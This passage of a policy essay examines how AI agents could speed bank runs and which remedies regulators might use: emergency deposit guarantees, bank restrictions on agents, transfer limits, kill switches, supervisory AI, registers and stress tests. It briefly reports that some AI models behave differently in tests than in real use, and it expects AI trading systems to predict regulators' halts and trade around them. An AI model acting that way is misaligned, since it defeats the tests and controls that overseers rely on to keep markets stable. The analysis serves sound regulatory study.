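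The worry that insuring larger deposits would encourage banks to take more risk has some historical basis. Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 in 1980, and many savings institutions then used insured deposits to make risky loans. Their failures cost taxpayers about $124 billion. But a restaurant owner with $2 million in a payroll account is unlikely to study her bank's bond portfolio, so insuring all of her money would do little to reduce depositors' scrutiny of banks. The case for insuring a company that employs a finance director is weaker. Regulators would have to watch banks' risks more closely either way.

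A cheaper option is to give payment accounts unlimited insurance only during an emergency. ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (2026) lists a bill from Representative Andy Barr that would direct the FDIC and NCUA to set up emergency guarantees for these accounts. Maxine Waters had earlier proposed letting regulators do this for nine months, as American Banker's *Deposit insurance reform momentum slows in House* reported. Either proposal could remove the need for Congress to vote during a run. But officials would still have to declare the emergency, and AI agents could withdraw a great deal of money before they did.

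Congress has already made it easier for banks to divide large deposits among themselves, in the housing law of July 2026. In *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks*, Eugene Ludwig (2026) welcomed this change but argued that it should not replace broader protection. Ludwig used to run the OCC and co-founded a company that arranges such deposits, so he has an interest in the subject. The March bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

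### Can banks slow the agents down?

In October 2026 three of the largest US banks began restricting other companies' AI agents. JPMorgan said it would block them until its own protective tools were ready. Citi does not let them log in or make transactions, but customers can share read-only information with approved services. Bank of America is limiting them while it works out who should pay for agents' mistakes, and thinks a person should approve money leaving an account. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions.

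Blocking agents also protects the banks' profits. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. It found that US checking accounts pay 0.1 percent on average, while agents could move the money to accounts paying between 3.3 and 5 percent. Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3 percent on them would cost about $47 billion a year. Regulators should therefore ask whether a restriction makes the bank safer. A permanent ban would also push some customers to share their passwords with agents, which makes those agents harder to spot.

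Banks could instead admit only approved agents and control what they can do. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, points to digital identities for agents as a possible remedy. An agent would present a credential that names its customer, lists the actions it may take and expires on a set date. The bank could then tell the customer's agent from a criminal's and cancel that agent's permission if something went wrong.

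In his November speech, Michael Barr called for banks to verify consent for specific actions, and for technical controls on what agents can do and constraints based on both rules and values, according to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026). Breeden raised many of the same issues in June, including how customers can safely authorise a series of payments and who is liable if one is wrong. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should apply to agents.

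Asking the customer to approve every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and Breeden thinks relying on a person each time is unlikely to be realistic. A bank could let an agent buy groceries freely and ask the customer only when the agent tries to send a large sum to a new account. This would stop a faulty or stolen agent from emptying the account overnight. It would do less in a real panic, because a customer asked whether her agent may move her savings to a safer bank will probably say yes. Thousands of these requests could even spread the alarm.

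Transfer limits work whether or not the customer agrees. If each company at the hypothetical bank could withdraw no more than 10 percent of its uninsured balance per hour without a further check, at most $6 billion could leave each hour. The bank's $30 billion would then last at least five hours instead of 43 minutes, giving the Federal Reserve time to examine more collateral.

Limits like these would seriously inconvenience companies. A firm with $2 million might need $1.5 million on payday, so the bank would have to exempt wages and payments to regular suppliers. If only one bank adopted the limits, its largest customers might move to a competitor, so regulators would probably have to apply them to all banks. Checks at the receiving bank cannot replace the limits, because an AI agent could open an account there months before any trouble. Krogstrup and colleagues note that AI tools may be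 able to open accounts for customers who have uploaded their documents and given permission.

### How an expected suspension can start a run

A complete suspension of withdrawals gives the authorities the most time, but depositors who see it coming may rush to leave first. Suppose a company knows that its bank is sound, but a suspension would make it miss payroll, which would cost it $100,000. If moving its money costs $1,000 in staff time and inconvenience, the company should leave when it thinks the chance of a suspension is above 1 percent. If an AI agent can move the money for $10, that threshold falls to 0.01 percent. Each company that leaves also makes a suspension more likely for the others.

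A rule adopted in 2014 let a US money market fund suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days if its cash and easily sold assets fell below 30 percent of its total assets. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds that were closer to this limit. The threat of a suspension did harm even though no fund suspended withdrawals, and the Securities and Exchange Commission removed the provision in 2023.

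AI agents would make the problem worse because they can watch for the trigger continuously. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, speed gives agents a reason to act before people do, and a suspension would increase the reward for acting early.

A suspension does less harm if customers can still pay wages and basic bills, and if it ends after a day or two. Applying it to every bank at once would make it less likely to drive money from one bank to another, but would disrupt the whole economy. Officials should avoid tying it to a number that agents can watch. A voluntary commitment by depositors might avoid that problem. In the FRAIL experiment, banks survived more often when depositors could choose to lock up their money together.

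### Circuit breakers and kill switches

In her Sintra speech, Breeden also asked whether markets need guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She said the Bank of England's experiments with a simulated market could help to answer this question.

Unlike a circuit breaker, a kill switch shuts down only particular programs and can act before prices have moved much. Firms already have kill switches, and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $440 million in about 45 minutes, because staff could not quickly find and stop the problem.

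Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that trading halts will contain AI as well as they have contained simpler high-speed programs. They expect AI systems to predict what regulators will do and find ways around it, for example by trading in another market. If trading stops after a fall of 7 percent, a program might start selling at 6 percent so that the halt doesn't leave it unable to sell.

Even without AI, investors have rushed to sell after a trading halt. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 percent and ended it for the day after 7 percent. On 7 January, investors hurried to sell as soon as the pause ended, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators dropped the rule after four days. In the United States, the exchanges' own review concluded that the halts of March 2020 had calmed trading. One difference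 is that US prices can fall another 6 percentage points between the first halt and the next, compared with 2 points in China.

Market regulators could therefore leave wide gaps between the limits and halt trading in shares, futures and related products together. They cannot easily halt trading abroad or in cryptocurrency markets, which never close.

A market-wide kill switch for AI would raise further problems. Regulators would have to know which orders came from the faulty model, and shutting it down could also remove buyers or leave funds exposed to risks they had used the model to offset. The switch would also be a tempting target for hackers. There is still time to test these designs. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Barr said in November that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously.

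### Could supervisors use AI themselves?

Central banks already use AI, mainly to analyse information. Breeden (2026) told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the Bank of England uses it to study large data sets, which could help it forecast economic growth and predict which banks might get into trouble. The PRA is exploring language models that can extract data from documents and answer supervisors' questions. Barr (2025) said the Federal Reserve had also been exploring AI in its own operations for some time.

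An automatic alarm would be the most immediately useful preparation for a run. At $42 billion an hour, the hypothetical bank would lose $3.5 billion in the first five minutes. A program monitoring payments could alert the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC at 9:05 a.m., perhaps before the bank's managers understood what was happening. That would save time, but the bank would still lack the collateral it needed.

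Danielsson and Uthemann want regulators to go much further and connect their AI directly to the systems of banks and other regulators. Supervisors now rely heavily on long reports, data files and conversations with staff. With a direct link, a regulator could query each bank's system about how it would respond to a fall in bond prices, add up the responses, and then query the systems again.

Suppose five banks each plan to sell $10 billion of bonds, but the market can absorb only $20 billion without another sharp fall in price. In the next round of the exercise, the regulator sends the lower price to the banks' systems and learns whether they would sell even more. It could then test whether an offer to lend against the bonds would stop the sales. The Bank of England has already run an exercise of this kind with people. Danielsson and Uthemann say AI could run it faster and in more than two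 rounds.

The answers may not be reliable, however. Breeden cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. A bank might also adjust its system to give answers that please its regulator. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves argue that AI is least reliable in crises unlike any in its training data, and this applies to a regulator's AI as much as to a bank's. The links would also give hackers a new way in, so regulators should start by using them for exercises and keep them separate from systems that can move money.

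Banks may also be unwilling to hand over confidential data. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest federated learning, in which each bank trains a model on its own computers and shares only the resulting settings. This would keep customer records inside the bank, but it could make the banks' models more alike, which is one of the dangers the two researchers want to reduce.

They expect regulators to work with private companies rather than build all this themselves. If those companies also supply the banks, the regulator's AI may have the same blind spots as the systems it is supposed to watch.

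### Registers of AI use

Danielsson and Uthemann also propose a register in which financial firms record every AI system they use for important work. If one supplier's model failed, regulators could look up which banks depended on it and for what. Without a register, they would have to call the banks one by one.

In the UK, the Bank of England and the FCA instead survey financial firms about their use of AI every two years, and Breeden's April letter said that the fourth survey would take place in 2026. In her speech, she said that the length of software task AI models can complete had been doubling roughly every four months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in the two years between surveys.

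Surveys can also show that people are worried without showing where the danger is. Reuters reported that about 87 percent of the people the Federal Reserve consulted for its November report named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, but a supervisor cannot learn from this which banks share a model. The EU's registers of technology contracts are more useful for this, though a contract with a cloud company may not show which models the bank uses through it.

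A detailed register would be a burden, especially for small banks, and much of it could soon be out of date. Regulators could reduce the work by covering only systems that move money, approve loans or trade, and could keep the register current by requiring firms to update it whenever they change one of those systems. Even a complete register would leave out the assistants that depositors use, unless regulators also asked banks how many agents were logging in and which companies had made them.

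### Stress tests for an AI crisis

The Treasury Committee wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. In her reply, Breeden agreed that such tests were valuable but did not promise a separate AI test. She rejected the accusation that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. Bank staff were developing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, and would use them to make sure the Bank's broader stress tests covered a wide range of outcomes.

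An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools. Firms can use these scenarios in their own exercises. In Sintra, Breeden suggested that central banks might eventually build a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed computer model that simulates how banks and investors react to one another.

A test of how quickly a bank can respond does not depend much on what causes the crisis. That is useful because the next crisis may start in a way that nobody has thought to test, and banks may prepare for a published scenario and neglect others. Supervisors could tell a bank without warning that half of its uninsured deposits will leave within an hour, then measure how long the bank takes to calculate what it needs, request a loan and receive a small real payment from the central bank. A second test could make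 the bank's main records unavailable. Banks that failed either test would have to pledge more collateral or fix their procedures.
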